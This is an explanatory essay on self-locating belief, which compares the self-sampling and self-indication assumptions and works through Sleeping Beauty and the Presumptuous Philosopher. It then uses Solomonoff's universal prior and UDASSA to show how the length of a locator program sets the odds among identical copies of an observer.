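# How a universal prior assigns odds among identical copies of an observer

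## The question, the two counting rules and the universal prior

Self-locating belief is a person's belief about who, where and when they are, as distinct from their belief about what the world is like. Such beliefs are hard for probability theory to handle when a person may have exact copies. For example, suppose a machine in an otherwise empty world tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the machine makes one person. If it lands tails, the machine makes two people, in two identical rooms, and gives each of them exactly the memories and surroundings that the one person would have had on heads. You wake up as one of the people it made, all of whom know how the machine works.

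You can now ask which copy you are if the coin landed tails, and you can also ask how the coin landed. The first question is only about your place in a world whose contents you already know, while the second is about the world itself. The second seems to have the usual answer for a fair coin, 1/2, but people have disagreed for decades about whether the answer should change because there are two places you might be if the coin landed tails and only one if it landed heads.

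Copies, here, are observers with exactly the same observations and memories, since any difference you could notice would help you work out which one you were. A self-locating hypothesis combines a claim about what the world is like with a claim about which observer in it you are, as in "The coin landed tails and I am in the second room." Elga (2000), in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, points to the philosopher David Lewis's formal version, the centered world, which is a possible world with one individual and one time marked in it. The time matters because one person at two moments can be in the same predicament as two people at one moment. Many writers therefore assign probabilities to observer-moments, each of which is an observer's experience at one instant. Bostrom (2002), in *Anthropic Bias*, allows an observer-moment a short duration and points out that the exact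 length makes no difference as long as all observer-moments are equally long and short enough for the problem.

### Two ways to count

Nearly everyone assigns equal odds to being each of the copies. Elga argues that being one copy feels just like being the other, and the same facts about the world hold in both cases, so even a very cautious principle of indifference applies. The universal prior gives a reason to doubt this answer too. For the question about the coin, there are two well-known rules, both named by Bostrom.

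The self-sampling assumption (SSA) is the rule that you should reason as if you were drawn at random from all the actual observers in a set called your reference class. Bostrom and Ćirković explain in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption* that talk of random draws is shorthand for a set of conditional probabilities: how likely you should think it is that you are a particular observer, given that the world is a particular way.

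Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you multiply each world's prior probability by the number of observers in it who could be you, then rescale so that the total is 1.

Suppose a world has prior probability *P* and contains *n* observers in your reference class, *k* of whom are exactly like you. SSA multiplies *P* by *k/n*, the chance that a random draw from the class picks someone exactly like you. SIA multiplies *P* by *k*. In the coin example, heads has *n* = 1 and *k* = 1, and tails has *n* = 2 and *k* = 2. Under SSA both factors are 1, so heads and tails each keep probability 1/2. Under SIA the weights are 1/2 and 1, which normalize to 1/3 for heads and 2/3 for tails.

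Bostrom and Ćirković write SIA a little differently. In their formula, the probability that there are *n* observers, given that you exist, is proportional to *n* times its prior, where *n* counts all observers, whether or not they resemble you. Applying SSA to the rest of your evidence then multiplies this by *k/n*, which leaves a factor of *k*, so the result is the same. Because *n* cancels, people who accept SIA can mostly ignore the reference class.

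People who use SSA alone can't avoid choosing a reference class. Bostrom's version of the machine, with heads and tails swapped to match the convention used here, makes a black-bearded man on heads, and a black-bearded man and a white-bearded man on tails, all in the dark. When the lights come on, you see that your beard is black. SSA gives heads 2/3, because everyone on heads has a black beard and only half of the people on tails do. (SIA gives 1/2.) If the machine puts a rock in the second room instead of the white-bearded man, SSA gives heads 1/2, because a rock is not an observer and so is not in the class. SSA's answer therefore depends on where the class ends between a man and a rock.

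Exact copies of you always belong in your reference class. Bostrom argues that if you leave out somebody whose state you cannot tell from your own, you give probability zero to being a person you may well be. You can choose whom else to include, and the choice matters even when everybody who might be you is an exact copy. Add *N* bystanders to the coin case, people who exist however the coin lands and who know that they are bystanders. If they count as members of your class, SSA gives heads a probability of (*N* + 2)/(3*N* + 4). This is 1/2 with no bystanders and about 0.36 with eight, and it approaches 1/3, which is SIA's answer, as *N* grows. The two rules therefore disagree most in small worlds with few or no outside observers. The mathematician Barlow (2025), in *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers*, reports a similar result for one of his cosmological models, where the two rules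 lead to nearly the same inferences when there are many observers and many independent parts.

### Sleeping Beauty

The best-known test case uses one person at two times instead of two people. Researchers put a woman to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, after giving her a drug that erases her memory of the Monday waking. She knows the plan. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

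SIA gives Sleeping Beauty a probability of 1/3 for heads, and SSA gives 1/2 if her reference class contains only her own wakings. Elga sets out a quick argument for each answer. The argument for 1/2 is that she already knew the coin was fair and that she would wake, so she learns nothing new on waking. The argument for 1/3 is that if the experiment is repeated many times, about a third of all wakings will follow heads.

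He then defends 1/3 with an argument that relies neither on bets nor on SIA. On waking, she is in one of three predicaments: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, or tails and Tuesday. If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to favour one day over the other, so the two tails predicaments must be equally likely. The researchers can just as well toss the coin on Monday evening, since they wake her on Monday whatever happens. If she learned that it was Monday, her confidence in heads should then be 1/2, because the coin is fair and has not yet been tossed. So heads and Monday is as likely as tails and Monday, which makes all three predicaments equally likely, with a probability of 1/3 each.

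Someone who wants to keep 1/2 has to reject one of these steps. SSA with the narrow class assigns 1/2 to heads-and-Monday and 1/4 each to tails-and-Monday and tails-and-Tuesday. When she learns that it is Monday, she rules out tails-and-Tuesday, and the probability of heads rises to 2/3, even if the coin has not been tossed yet. Barlow calls people who accept this result standard halfers. Double halfers keep 1/2 both before and after she learns the day, and Barlow objects that this requires them to redefine conditional probability.

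Barlow also proves that some such sacrifice is unavoidable. He imagines cells, a random selection of which contain identical observers, and considers three attractive principles. The first is indifference among the occupied cells. The second, which he calls equivalent information, is that an observer who learns which cell she is in should agree about the outside world with an outsider who has learned that this very cell is occupied. The third is a form of Lewis's Principal Principle, which says that her probability for an outside event should equal its objective chance, given that there is at least one observer. With a technical condition about events of probability zero, no assignment of probabilities satisfies all three unless the number of observers is certain in advance. If one gives up the Principal Principle, exactly one assignment satisfies the other requirements, under a mild condition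 on how the possible sets of occupied cells overlap. It gives an event *F* the probability E[1_*F* · *X*]/E[*X*], where *X* is the number of observers and 1_*F* is 1 if *F* happens and 0 otherwise. For the coin this is (1/2)/(3/2) = 1/3, and in general it is SIA. If one keeps the Principal Principle and indifference, the natural assignment is the halfer's.

That is probably the clearest available statement of each side's drawbacks, but it does not settle which side is right. Barlow cites a review by Winkler that treats 1/3 as the majority view among philosophers, but adds that all known approaches lead to paradox somewhere. Bostrom (2006), in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, rejects both answers in favour of a hybrid.

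### The Presumptuous Philosopher

SIA runs into problems when the number of observers is very large. Bostrom imagines that in the year 2100 physicists have narrowed the candidates for a final theory to two. According to T1 the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and according to T2 it contains a trillion trillion trillion. The theories are otherwise equally good, so the physicists give them even odds and prepare a cheap experiment to decide between them. A philosopher tells them the experiment is unnecessary because, by SIA, T2 is about a trillion times more likely to be true.

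On SIA the philosopher is right. The priors are equal, and T2 has 10^36 observers against 10^24 for T1, so the odds are 10^12 to 1 in favor of T2. The physicists and the philosopher do not know their place in the cosmic order of births, so for all they know, they could be any of those observers. On SSA the odds stay even. If people in their position make up the same fraction of all observers under both theories, a random draw is equally likely to pick one of them under either.

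In a sequel by Bostrom and Ćirković, the physicists run a similar experiment on two further theories, which agree about the size of the universe but differ a trillionfold in how densely observers populate it. The result goes against the more crowded theory, with a one-in-a-million chance of error. The philosopher started at a trillion to one in favour of that theory, so he still favours it by a million to one and bets on it again.

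People dislike SIA because it lets someone settle questions of physics by reasoning alone and, in the limit, makes an infinite universe certain if it is possible at all. The complaint about SSA is that its answers depend on an arbitrary reference class and can make the size of a future population into evidence about a coin that nobody has tossed yet. Bostrom illustrates the complaint about SSA with Quantum Joe, who is alone in the cosmos and builds a device that outputs a random digit. Unless the digit is zero, another machine will make ten thousand clones of him. Joe knows that he is the original. If the clones would be in his reference class, being the original is certain on a zero and has a chance of 1 in 10,001 otherwise, so SSA makes him about 99.9 percent sure of a zero, even though its physical chance is 10 percent. Bostrom avoids this result by letting different observer-moments use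 different reference classes, but this leaves a good deal to the judgment of whoever chooses the classes.

The physicist Ken Olum, to whom Bostrom and Ćirković were replying, did not count the Presumptuous Philosopher against SIA. He accepted that the philosopher would be right if the priors were equal, but suggested that perhaps they should not be. We rightly become more sceptical of a stranger's promise to repay a borrowed dollar as the promised sum rises, and a theory's prior might likewise fall as the universe it describes gets larger. Bostrom and Ćirković answer that scientists who prefer simple theories try to minimise independent assumptions and free parameters, not matter or space. Cosmologists readily suppose that the universe is enormous.

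At this point, both sides need a definition of simplicity exact enough to compute with.

[Correction: the sentence above is garbled and should read: "Both sides need a definition of simplicity exact enough to compute with."]

### The universal prior

Ray Solomonoff proposed such a definition in the early 1960s, as part of a general theory of prediction. He treated every hypothesis as a computer program and gave shorter programs more probability.

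The universal prior is built from a universal machine, a computer that can imitate any other computer given the right program. A laptop with unlimited memory would be one. The machine reads a string of 0s and 1s, computes, and prints another string. If a fair coin toss sets each input bit, the chance of getting a particular program ℓ bits long is 2^(−ℓ). This chance is the program's weight, and each extra bit halves it.

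These weights can serve as probabilities only if they add up to at most 1. If every string counted as a program, the sum would be infinite, because there are 2^ℓ strings of length ℓ, each with weight 2^(−ℓ), so every length would contribute a total of 1. Requiring that no program is the beginning of another keeps the sum from exceeding 1. A set of programs that meets this requirement is called a prefix-free code.

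| Codeword | Length | Weight | Share of the line from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 to 1/2 |
| 10 | 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 to 3/4 |
| 110 | 3 | 1/8 | 3/4 to 7/8 |
| 111 | 3 | 1/8 | 7/8 to 1 |

The weights add up to exactly 1. A reader can also split a run of these words without any spaces, since 110010111 can only be 110, 0, 10, 111. In the code 0, 01, 10, 11, the word 0 begins 01, so the string 010 could be either 0, 10 or 01, 0, and the weights add up to 5/4.

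The Kraft inequality is the result that the weights 2^(−ℓ) of any prefix-free code add up to at most 1. The last column of the table shows why. Each codeword, read as the start of a binary fraction, corresponds to an interval between 0 and 1 whose length is the codeword's weight. Two intervals could overlap only if one codeword were a prefix of the other, which never happens in a prefix-free code. The intervals therefore fit side by side between 0 and 1, so their lengths add up to at most 1.

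The universal prior of a string *x* is the chance that the machine prints *x* when it runs on random bits:

M(*x*) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(*p*)) over all programs *p* that print *x*.

In the simplest version the program prints *x* and halts. To predict a stream with no natural end, one counts the inputs that lead the machine to print something beginning with *x*. Solomonoff induction is prediction by conditioning on the stream so far: drop every program that disagrees with the data, and let the rest vote according to their weights. Suppose the data are 010101 and only two programs survive, one of 10 bits that repeats 01 for ever and one of 14 bits that prints 01 three times and then only 1s. Their weights stand at 16 to 1, so the next bit is 0 with probability 16/17. (The lengths are invented. A real calculation would include infinitely many programs.)

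The Kolmogorov complexity of a string *x*, written K(*x*), is the length of the shortest program that prints *x* and halts. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A typical record of a million coin tosses has a complexity of about a million bits, because there are far fewer short programs than there are strings of that length. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length have a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

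M(*x*) adds up all the programs for *x*, while K(*x*) depends only on the shortest. The coding theorem, which Leonid Levin proved in the 1970s, connects them:

2^(−K(*x*)) ≤ M(*x*) ≤ C · 2^(−K(*x*)),

where C is a constant that depends on the machine and not on *x*. The left half is obvious, since the shortest program is one term of the sum. The right half is more surprising. Suppose that 1,024 programs of 60 bits each all print *x*. Together they weigh 2^(−50), and by the theorem *x* must then have a single program of roughly 50 bits, give or take a constant. One can build it from a routine that runs all programs in parallel, keeps a tally of the weight behind each output, and assigns each output a codeword whose length fits its tally. The Kraft inequality guarantees enough codewords. The routine is the same size for every *x*, which is where the constant comes from. (For the version that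 predicts endless streams, the match between the sum and the shortest program is slightly looser.)

Everything so far depends on the choice of machine, but the invariance theorem limits how much. If U and V are both universal, some fixed program makes U simulate V, and putting it in front of any program for V gives a program for U with the same output. A string's complexities on the two machines therefore differ by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the string.

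A constant of 100 bits corresponds to a factor of about 10^30 in probability. In ordinary prediction, this factor matters less and less as data come in. Solomonoff proved that if a computable process generates the stream, the total expected squared error of his predictions over the infinite future is at most about 0.35 times the complexity of that process. A poor choice of machine therefore adds only a finite amount of expected error. But exact copies see the same data as long as they remain copies, so no observation favours one over the other, and the odds the machine set between them at the start do not change.

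The prior is also uncomputable. Finding the shortest program for a string requires knowing which of the shorter programs eventually print it and which run forever, and Alan Turing showed that no general procedure can decide this. In the comments under Yudkowsky (2021), *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction*, the commenter gjm notes that one can still run all programs up to some length for some number of steps, with an absurd amount of computation, but that without a limit on running time a shorter program might always turn up later. He would keep the prior as a promising heuristic and prefer one explanation to another where we can argue credibly that it has a shorter program. That is a sensible standard for problems about copies, where nobody computes M and people argue about how many bits a description would need.

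### Why a prior over programs has to locate an observer

Ordinary scientific inference already depends on self-location, though this is rarely obvious. Bostrom gives an example from cosmology in *Anthropic Principles*, the chapter where he introduces SSA. Suppose one theory puts the temperature of the cosmic background radiation at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero and a rival puts it at 3.1. If the universe is large and varied enough, somebody gets each possible reading, including mistaken ones, whichever theory is true. Both theories therefore make it nearly certain that somebody reads 2.7, so that fact cannot favour either. Our measurements count as evidence only because the theories differ in how likely they make it that we, in particular, get a given reading.

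SSA and SIA supply this missing link as separate rules, which take the probabilities of worlds and spread them over observers. Solomonoff induction leaves no room for a separate rule, because the string it predicts is already one observer's data. A program that printed the full history of the coin-tossing machine, including both rooms and their contents, would print the wrong string. To match the data, a program must print what one person sees, so it must either pick out that person from a world or generate the observations without simulating a world.

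In the coin case, at least three programs print exactly what you see. One generates the heads world and prints what its only occupant sees. Two others generate the tails world and print what the occupant of one room sees, one program for each room. The odds between the two rooms are the ratio of the two tails programs' weights. The odds of heads against tails are the ratio of the heads program's weight to the combined weight of the tails programs. Both odds therefore depend on how many bits a program needs to specify which copy you are.

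## Writing "I am this copy" as a program

As a program, the hypothesis that the coin landed tails and you are in the second room has two parts. The world program makes the machine compute a world, including its laws, its starting state, the coin landing tails, and both rooms with everything in them. The locator makes the machine find one observer in that world and print what that observer sees. Both parts come from prefix-free codes, so the machine can tell where the world program ends and the locator begins.

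If the world program has *w* bits and the locator has *l* bits, the hypothesis has weight 2^(−(*w* + *l*)). This equals 2^(−*w*) × 2^(−*l*), a prior for the world times a factor for your place in it. If the tails world takes 500 bits and locating the second room takes 12 (both figures are invented), the weight is 2^(−512).

If the copies are exact, the programs for the two rooms print the same string. M(*x*) adds up the weights of all the programs that print *x*, so you cannot tell from M alone which room you are in. Issa Rice's wiki page *UDASSA* raises this worry about Sleeping Beauty, and suggests storing each waking's number in a part of her brain that she cannot consult, so that the strings differ. It is simpler to treat each program as a separate hypothesis, as Solomonoff induction already does. The two programs' outputs differ once you open the door and read the room number. Until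 then, your probability of being in the second room is the weight of the programs that take your data from that room, divided by the weight of all the programs that print your data.

### From the everything-list to UDASSA

The idea comes from the everything-list, a mailing list that the computer engineer Wei Dai started for people who wanted to discuss whether all possible universes exist. In *ANNOUNCE: the "everything" mailing list* (1998), he asked, among other things, for a reasonable prior distribution for the universe he was in. The papers he listed as starting points included one by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who had imagined a Great Programmer writing a single program that runs every computable universe.

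Schmidhuber's picture suggests a weight for each universe, based on the length of the program that generates it, but not for the observers inside it. Dai proposed on the list adding a second program that takes the universe as input and prints one observer-moment. If the universe's program has *n* bits and the second program has *m*, that universe contributes 2^(−(*n* + *m*)) to the observer-moment's weight.

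UDASSA is the proposal to apply the universal prior directly to observer-moments. UD stands for the universal distribution, another name for the universal prior, and ASSA for the absolute self-selection assumption. The programmer Hal Finney named the proposal and described it in *UD + ASSA* (Finney, 2005). A web page, *Summary of UDASSA*, has nearly the same text.

Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, reached almost the same formula by asking how to judge theories in physics. His theory consists of a program *q* that prints a universe and a program *s* that reads the universe and prints one subject's observations. To avoid arguments about human minds, he uses a video camera as the subject, so *s* must encode where the camera is, which way it points and how well it records. Among all pairs that reproduce your observations so far, he selects the one with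 the smallest Length(*q*) + Length(*s*). Dai measures length in the same way but adds up weights, whereas Hutter's rule picks a single pair and so gives no odds among copies.

Paul Christiano, a theoretical computer scientist, reinvented the idea in April 2011 in *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse*. Dai commented that it had been his main approach until he gave it up for a decision theory. Christiano added a note crediting Dai, and nine days later published a second post using the name UDASSA for the idea. He wrote that the framework had serious shortcomings but was the only one he would feel comfortable using for a real decision.

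Finney and Christiano mean different things by the "ASSA" in UDASSA. In *Summary of UDASSA*, the ASSA is Bostrom's SSA applied to observer-moments, which says you should think of your present observer-moment as randomly selected from all those in the universe. Taken literally, this makes every observer-moment equally likely, so the length of the locator would make no difference. But Finney relies on a looser statement, that you are more likely to be an information object with a high weight, and adds that the details of the ASSA are not fundamentally important.

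For Christiano, the ASSA removes a step from ordinary reasoning. Somebody using Solomonoff induction finds that the shortest explanation of her experience is a lawful world plus a description of her place in it, and she would normally conclude that this world is real. Christiano skips that conclusion and treats the probability distribution over experiences as basic, so the world is only part of the shortest way to specify an experience. Finney's view was similar. In *Re: Which is Fundamental?*, a message from May 2005, he called observer-moments our raw experience and the world a hypothesis that explains them, but he also pointed to the strong evidence that the world exists. Markus Müller's *Law without law* (2017) goes much further in Christiano's direction, starting from the states of observers and trying to recover physics from them.

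The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks the ASSA half adds little except metaphysics, for which Finney and Christiano offer almost no argument. You can use Solomonoff induction to predict your observations without believing that only information exists. He would rather call the approach "just do Solomonoff induction". That seems right for calculating the odds, since the descriptions are the same length whether or not one believes in the world they describe.

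### What an address costs

The observable universe has a volume of about 3.6 × 10^80 cubic metres, so picking out one cubic metre takes about 268 bits. The universe is about 4.4 × 10^17 seconds old, so picking out one second takes another 59 bits. Roughly 330 bits are therefore enough to point to any cubic metre at any second since the Big Bang. Finney estimated about 300 bits for a piece of space the size of a brain.

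Hutter gets a lower figure by counting objects. He estimates that about 3 × 10^22 stars have ever existed, so if you sort them by age, you can specify the Sun in 75 bits. Picking out the Earth from eight planets takes 3 more bits, and picking you out from seven billion people takes another 33, for a total of 111. But a program that counts these objects also needs definitions of stars, planets and people in terms of the world program's output, and Hutter's sum leaves these out. If the definitions take more than about 220 bits, it is shorter to specify the right cubic metre by its coordinates.

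The locator then has to turn a cubic metre of matter into observations. Finney wanted this part to encode the size of the brain, the arrangement of its neurons, and the tiny physical changes that correspond to a neuron firing. He thought the whole locator might still take less than 1,000 bits. That sounds optimistic, so the table below allows a million bits for the read-out alone, a deliberately generous guess. For the world program, the table uses Hutter's estimate that the standard model of particle physics plus gravity would fit into about ten pages of code, or 20,000 bytes. Hutter suspects that the shortest version would be perhaps a tenth of that length.

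| Part of the program | Bits |
|---|---|
| Laws and starting state | 160,000 |
| One cubic metre | 268 |
| One second | 59 |
| Reading out the observations | 1,000,000 |
| Total for a world program and locator | about 1.2 million |
| A direct record of one observer-moment, at one gigabyte | 8 billion |

The gigabyte is at the low end of Finney's guess for a single observer-moment. A lifetime's record is far longer. If your eyes send your brain ten million bits a second, eighty years of waking life is more than 10^16 bits. A good compression program would shrink this a great deal, because successive glances are so similar, but even a ten-thousandfold reduction would leave more than 10^12 bits.

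On these figures, the bare record has negligible weight compared with the lawful world. Carlsmith compares the case to the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly detailed picture that a very short formula generates. For a large, intricate region of it, the formula and the region's position make a much shorter description than a list of the pixels. Nelson (2007), in *What are the consequences of UD+ASSA?*, offered this kind of reasoning as a possible explanation of why we should not be extremely surprised to live in a lawful universe.

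The shortest world programs lose for a different reason, which is that they need long locators. Suppose a program writes out the binary numbers 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on forever. Its output contains every finite string, so it contains a record of your life. Hutter calls this an "All-a-Carte" world and points out that it is useless without a map reference. If your life consists of the eight bits 11010110, it appears as the 214th number in the list, so the locator has to contain the number 214, which is 11010110 in binary. A string might happen to appear early in the output, but there are too few short locators for this to happen often. For nearly every string, the locator is about as long as the string itself, so the world program saves nothing.

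Finney used a crystal to make the same point. Its atoms vibrate in so many ways that you can match the pattern of any experience by selecting the right atoms at the right moments. But the instructions for selecting them would have to contain the entire experience.

Schmidhuber's program, which runs every computable universe, does much better. Its locator must specify the program for your universe and your position within it, so the total length is that of an ordinary theory plus a constant. Hutter concludes that this multiverse theory is nearly as good as whatever theory physicists settle on, though slightly longer.

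Everyday scientific choices involve the same trade-off. In Hutter's example, the data are the astronomical tables available in 1600. A world program with the Earth at the centre produces them fairly directly. With the Sun at the centre the world program is simpler, but the locator must now convert the planets' positions into what somebody on a moving Earth would see. If both models fit the tables perfectly, the Sun-centred one wins only if it saves more bits in the world program than it adds to the locator. (It also fits the tables better, which decides the matter.)

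If the laws leave some events to chance, or if the universe splits into branches as in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the program also has to specify which outcomes you saw. In *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, Finney complained that the many-worlds universe is too big for Dai's scheme. Elsewhere he estimated an observer-moment's share of that universe at roughly one part in 2^(2^100), which would make the locator far longer than the experience it locates.

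Christiano's way of handling chance avoids most of this penalty. His program takes random outcomes from further input bits, and every set of outcomes that leads to your experience adds to its weight. Suppose there have been *r* chance events, each with two equally likely outcomes, and only *s* of them affect what you observe. A full set of outcomes has weight 2^(−*r*), and 2^(*r* − *s*) sets fit your data, so together they have weight 2^(−*s*). The events that don't affect your observations therefore don't lower the total weight. Many of the others would add bits to a bare record too, because they show up in your data as details that no rule predicts. The remaining penalty comes from the accidents that put somebody at your address in the first place, and it is hard to estimate.

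### Why not a small private world?

One reader of Christiano's 2011 post asked why the shortest explanation isn't solipsism, since locating you in a large universe takes a long address and a world that contained only you, or only your room, would need almost none.

Using a small world to remove the address entirely saves only about 330 bits, and the program must then specify everything that the large world would have produced by itself. Your brain contains traces of school, other people, and books about events before you were born. A program that starts with your brain has to include all of this in the starting state, which again takes gigabytes. The large universe can start from something simple and let the laws produce the detail over nearly fourteen billion years.

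Running the large universe and discarding everything except your neighbourhood doesn't help either, because the program still needs an address to specify which neighbourhood to keep. A smaller universe that follows the same laws and still produces you would help. Each time you halve the volume that the coordinates have to cover, you save one bit and the odds double. Solomonoff induction therefore favours smaller worlds, but only slightly, because the bits saved are few compared with those needed to write out a brain.

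This reply depends on the early universe having a short description. If specifying its starting state took more bits than specifying your brain, the private world would be more probable. Finney admitted he could only hope such worlds contribute little, since otherwise the theory could not explain what we see. Modern cosmology gives that hope some support, because the early universe appears to have been very uniform. Hutter makes a similar case from the history of astronomy. People moved from a world centred on themselves to one centred on the Earth, then on the Sun, and then on nothing in particular. Each move required extra bits to specify where they were, but very few compared with the gain in predictive power.

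### Does the program really divide in two?

Finney strongly suspected that the shortest program for your observations consists of a world program and a locator, but nothing above proves it. Carlsmith, who calls the locator a "claw", separates the idea into two assumptions. The work-tape assumption is that the shortest programs make the machine simulate a world on its work tape (its scratch space) and then extract an observer's data from that world. The input-tape assumption is that the program has one stretch of bits for the world and another for the extraction. Someone who accepts both assumptions can hold the world fixed and compare observers by the length of their locators.

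Carlsmith doubts the work-tape assumption because people have considered so few alternatives. They tend to think of a bare list and a simulated world, but the universal prior ranges over every computable way to produce a string. He considers two arguments for the assumption. The first argument is that an external world is intuitively the simplest explanation of our experience, so Solomonoff induction will settle on it. Carlsmith is more confident that the external world exists than that it is the simplest explanation. The second argument is that we live in an external world and Solomonoff induction converges on the truth. This comes close to assuming the answer, since the question was whether Solomonoff induction would lead us to an external world.

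He thinks the input-tape assumption is shakier, because a program might use the same bits both to describe the world and to locate the observer. For example, a very short locator could make the machine reread the world program as a set of coordinates. An observer at those coordinates would then have an extremely short address for no sensible reason.

The chain rule for Kolmogorov complexity, a standard theorem, resolves part of this doubt. Up to a constant, the shortest program for a world and a locator together is as long as the shortest program for the world plus the shortest program for the locator given the world's program. So if the work-tape assumption holds, and a fixed routine can recover the world and the locator from the shortest program, then a two-part program is at most a constant longer than that shortest program. Carlsmith's odd coordinates are a case in which consulting the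 world's program makes the locator short. The constant could still matter, because ten bits are negligible next to a gigabyte but would change the odds between two copies by a factor of about a thousand.

Christiano told Carlsmith in conversation that he did not endorse the two assumptions in any straightforward sense, and that he had not meant his 2011 post to be read that way. Another person present protested that they had based their whole worldview on a misreading of the post. Carlsmith finds the work-tape assumption more plausible than the other, but has questions about both. Calculations about copies nearly always rely on both assumptions, which are plausible but which nobody has derived from the universal prior.

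### Why you are not a quark

Carlsmith also worries that a short locator would point to something other than an observer, which would leave unexplained why you are a person and not a quark. The world program describes physics, so the things that take the fewest bits to point to should be physical things, such as a particle with a low number. "Observer" and "observation" are complicated ideas that would take many bits to define. A locator that simply picked a point in space and time would almost always return data from empty space or the inside of a star.

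Finney noticed that his theory seems to suggest you might be a table, or the number 3. He replied that being a table is so unlike what we call consciousness that we cannot relate to it, and that we should compare ourselves only with information objects of a similar nature and complexity. In effect, this brings back a reference class. *UDASSA* mentions an alternative, which is to keep the number 3 in the theory but give it no importance when you make decisions.

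The objection does little damage to the odds between copies. Those odds are conditional on your data, and every program that prints a quark's history has already dropped out because it prints the wrong string. The cost of reading observations out of a brain is also about the same for two copies with the same kind of brain, so it cancels. (It might not cancel for a person and a simulation of that person.)

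The objection is more serious for anyone who offers UDASSA as an explanation of why we have the experiences we do. Carlsmith suggests that someone committed to the theory could conclude, from the fact that they are not a quark, that locators for observers must be shorter than they look. But if we should have expected to be quarks, the theory made a bad prediction, and this response only revises an assumption afterward to fit the result. He concedes that SSA and SIA also take your being an observer as given rather than explaining it. Garrett (2011), in *The Observer Class Hypothesis*, thinks that cosmologists must understand why one should exist as an observer at all before they can define a typical one.

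### Four kinds of locator

People who discuss copies usually assume a particular kind of locator, often without saying so. Suppose a machine starts with one sleeper and doubles the number ten times, producing 1,024 identical sleepers, each in its own room. A program could pick out one of them in at least four ways.

The program can pick out a copy by its coordinates in space and time. *UDASSA* describes this as a binary search in which each bit halves the remaining region. If the rooms are the same size and fill a region evenly, the early bits locate the region and the last ten select a room. A bigger target needs fewer bits because the search can stop sooner. The program also needs an origin and a set of axes, and one commenter on Christiano's post objected that these are arbitrary choices with no physical meaning.

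A **search-and-index** program describes a type of thing, such as a sleeper in a numbered room, and then specifies which one. Hutter's list of stars works this way. The description can be long, but the index is short if few things match, however large the universe is. A code for whole numbers normally has shorter codewords for small numbers, so room 3 may take fewer bits to specify than room 900.

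The program can pick out an observer by a random draw. It describes a class of observers, counts the members, and uses further input bits to choose one. Specifying any one of the 1,024 sleepers then takes exactly ten bits on top of the description. Carlsmith notes that such a locator would behave much like SSA, with the description acting as the reference class. This method works only if the machine can finish counting the members.

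A program can track an observer by history, pointing to an early stage of the observer and following the observer forward. Something like this seems necessary for any record longer than a moment, because people and the Earth both move. A new 330-bit address for every second of an eighty-year life would take more than 800 billion bits. *UDASSA* therefore considers giving one full address and then following the person's consciousness, though it leaves open how many bits this would save. The tracking rule has to define what counts as the same observer from one moment to the next, and whenever the observer splits, the program needs another bit to specify which branch to follow. After ten doublings, each sleeper's locator is ten bits longer than it would be if the machine had made no copies.

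## Odds between identical copies in one world

Hold the world fixed, so that the only open question is which copy in it you are. Every hypothesis then contains the same world program of *w* bits, so the factor 2^(−*w*) cancels when you compare two copies. If copies *a* and *b* have locators of *l*_a and *l*_b bits, what remains is 2^(−*l*_a) against 2^(−*l*_b):

odds of *a* to *b* = 2^(*l*_b − *l*_a).

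If one copy's locator is one bit shorter than the other's, the odds are 2 to 1 in its favor. If it is ten bits shorter, they are 1,024 to 1. The odds are equal only when both locators have the same length.

Strictly, a copy's weight is the sum of the weights of all its locators. If *a* has two 12-bit locators and *b* has only one, *a* is twice as likely, even though their shortest locators are equally long. The coding theorem bounds such corrections by a constant factor, so people argue in terms of shortest locators, but a constant factor can matter a lot when comparing only two copies.

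By the Kraft inequality, the weights add up to at most 1, so at most 2^*k* copies can have locators of *k* bits or fewer. In a crowd of a million, at most 1,024 copies can have locators of ten bits or fewer.

### A million numbered rooms

Carlsmith imagines that God makes a million exact copies of a man called Joe and puts them in rooms numbered from 1 to 1,000,000. Each Joe knows this but cannot see his own number. SIA and SSA both give him one chance in a million of being in any particular room.

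Suppose the shortest locator is a fixed instruction to find the observer in the room with the following number, followed by that number in binary. All the Joes share the instruction, so the odds depend only on the number of digits. Room 1 needs one digit, and room 10 needs four, because ten in binary is 1010. Carlsmith's machine reads three symbols instead of two, so each extra digit divides the weight by 3. Room 1 is therefore 3^3 = 27 times likelier than room 10. Room 1,000,000 needs twenty digits, which makes it about 1.2 billion times less likely than room 1.

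A two-symbol machine has no spare symbol to mark where a number ends, and binary numbers are not a prefix-free code, since 1 is the beginning of 1010. We therefore can't convert the odds to bits just by replacing 27 with 2^3 = 8. One standard remedy, the Elias gamma code, puts zeros in front of the number, one fewer than it has digits. Room 1 becomes 1, room 2 becomes 010 and room 10 becomes 0001010. The number of zeros determines how many digits the machine reads next. Room 10 takes seven bits and room 1 takes one, so the odds are 2^6 = 64 to 1 in favor of room 1.

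Other codes give different odds. The Elias delta code writes the number of digits in gamma code, then the digits themselves without the leading 1, which makes it shorter than gamma code for large numbers. A program can also write every room number with twenty digits, padded with zeros on the left.

| How the locator writes the room number | Room 1 against room 10 | Room 1 against room 1,000,000 | Probability of room 1 |
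|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, on a three-symbol machine | 27 to 1 | 1.2 billion to 1 | 33% |
| Elias gamma code | 64 to 1 | 275 billion to 1 | 50% |
| Elias delta code | 128 to 1 | 134 million to 1 | 53% |
| Always twenty digits | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 0.0001% |

Carlsmith calls this favouring of some copies over others "soul magnetism", as if God threw a soul into the world and the Joes with short room numbers pulled it towards them. He finds the idea very hard to believe, because the Joes are equally real and physically alike, and he cannot see what a binary numeral has to do with which of them you are. On his machine, two rooms numbered 0 and 1 have even odds, but repainting the doors as 1 and 2 makes the odds 3 to 1.

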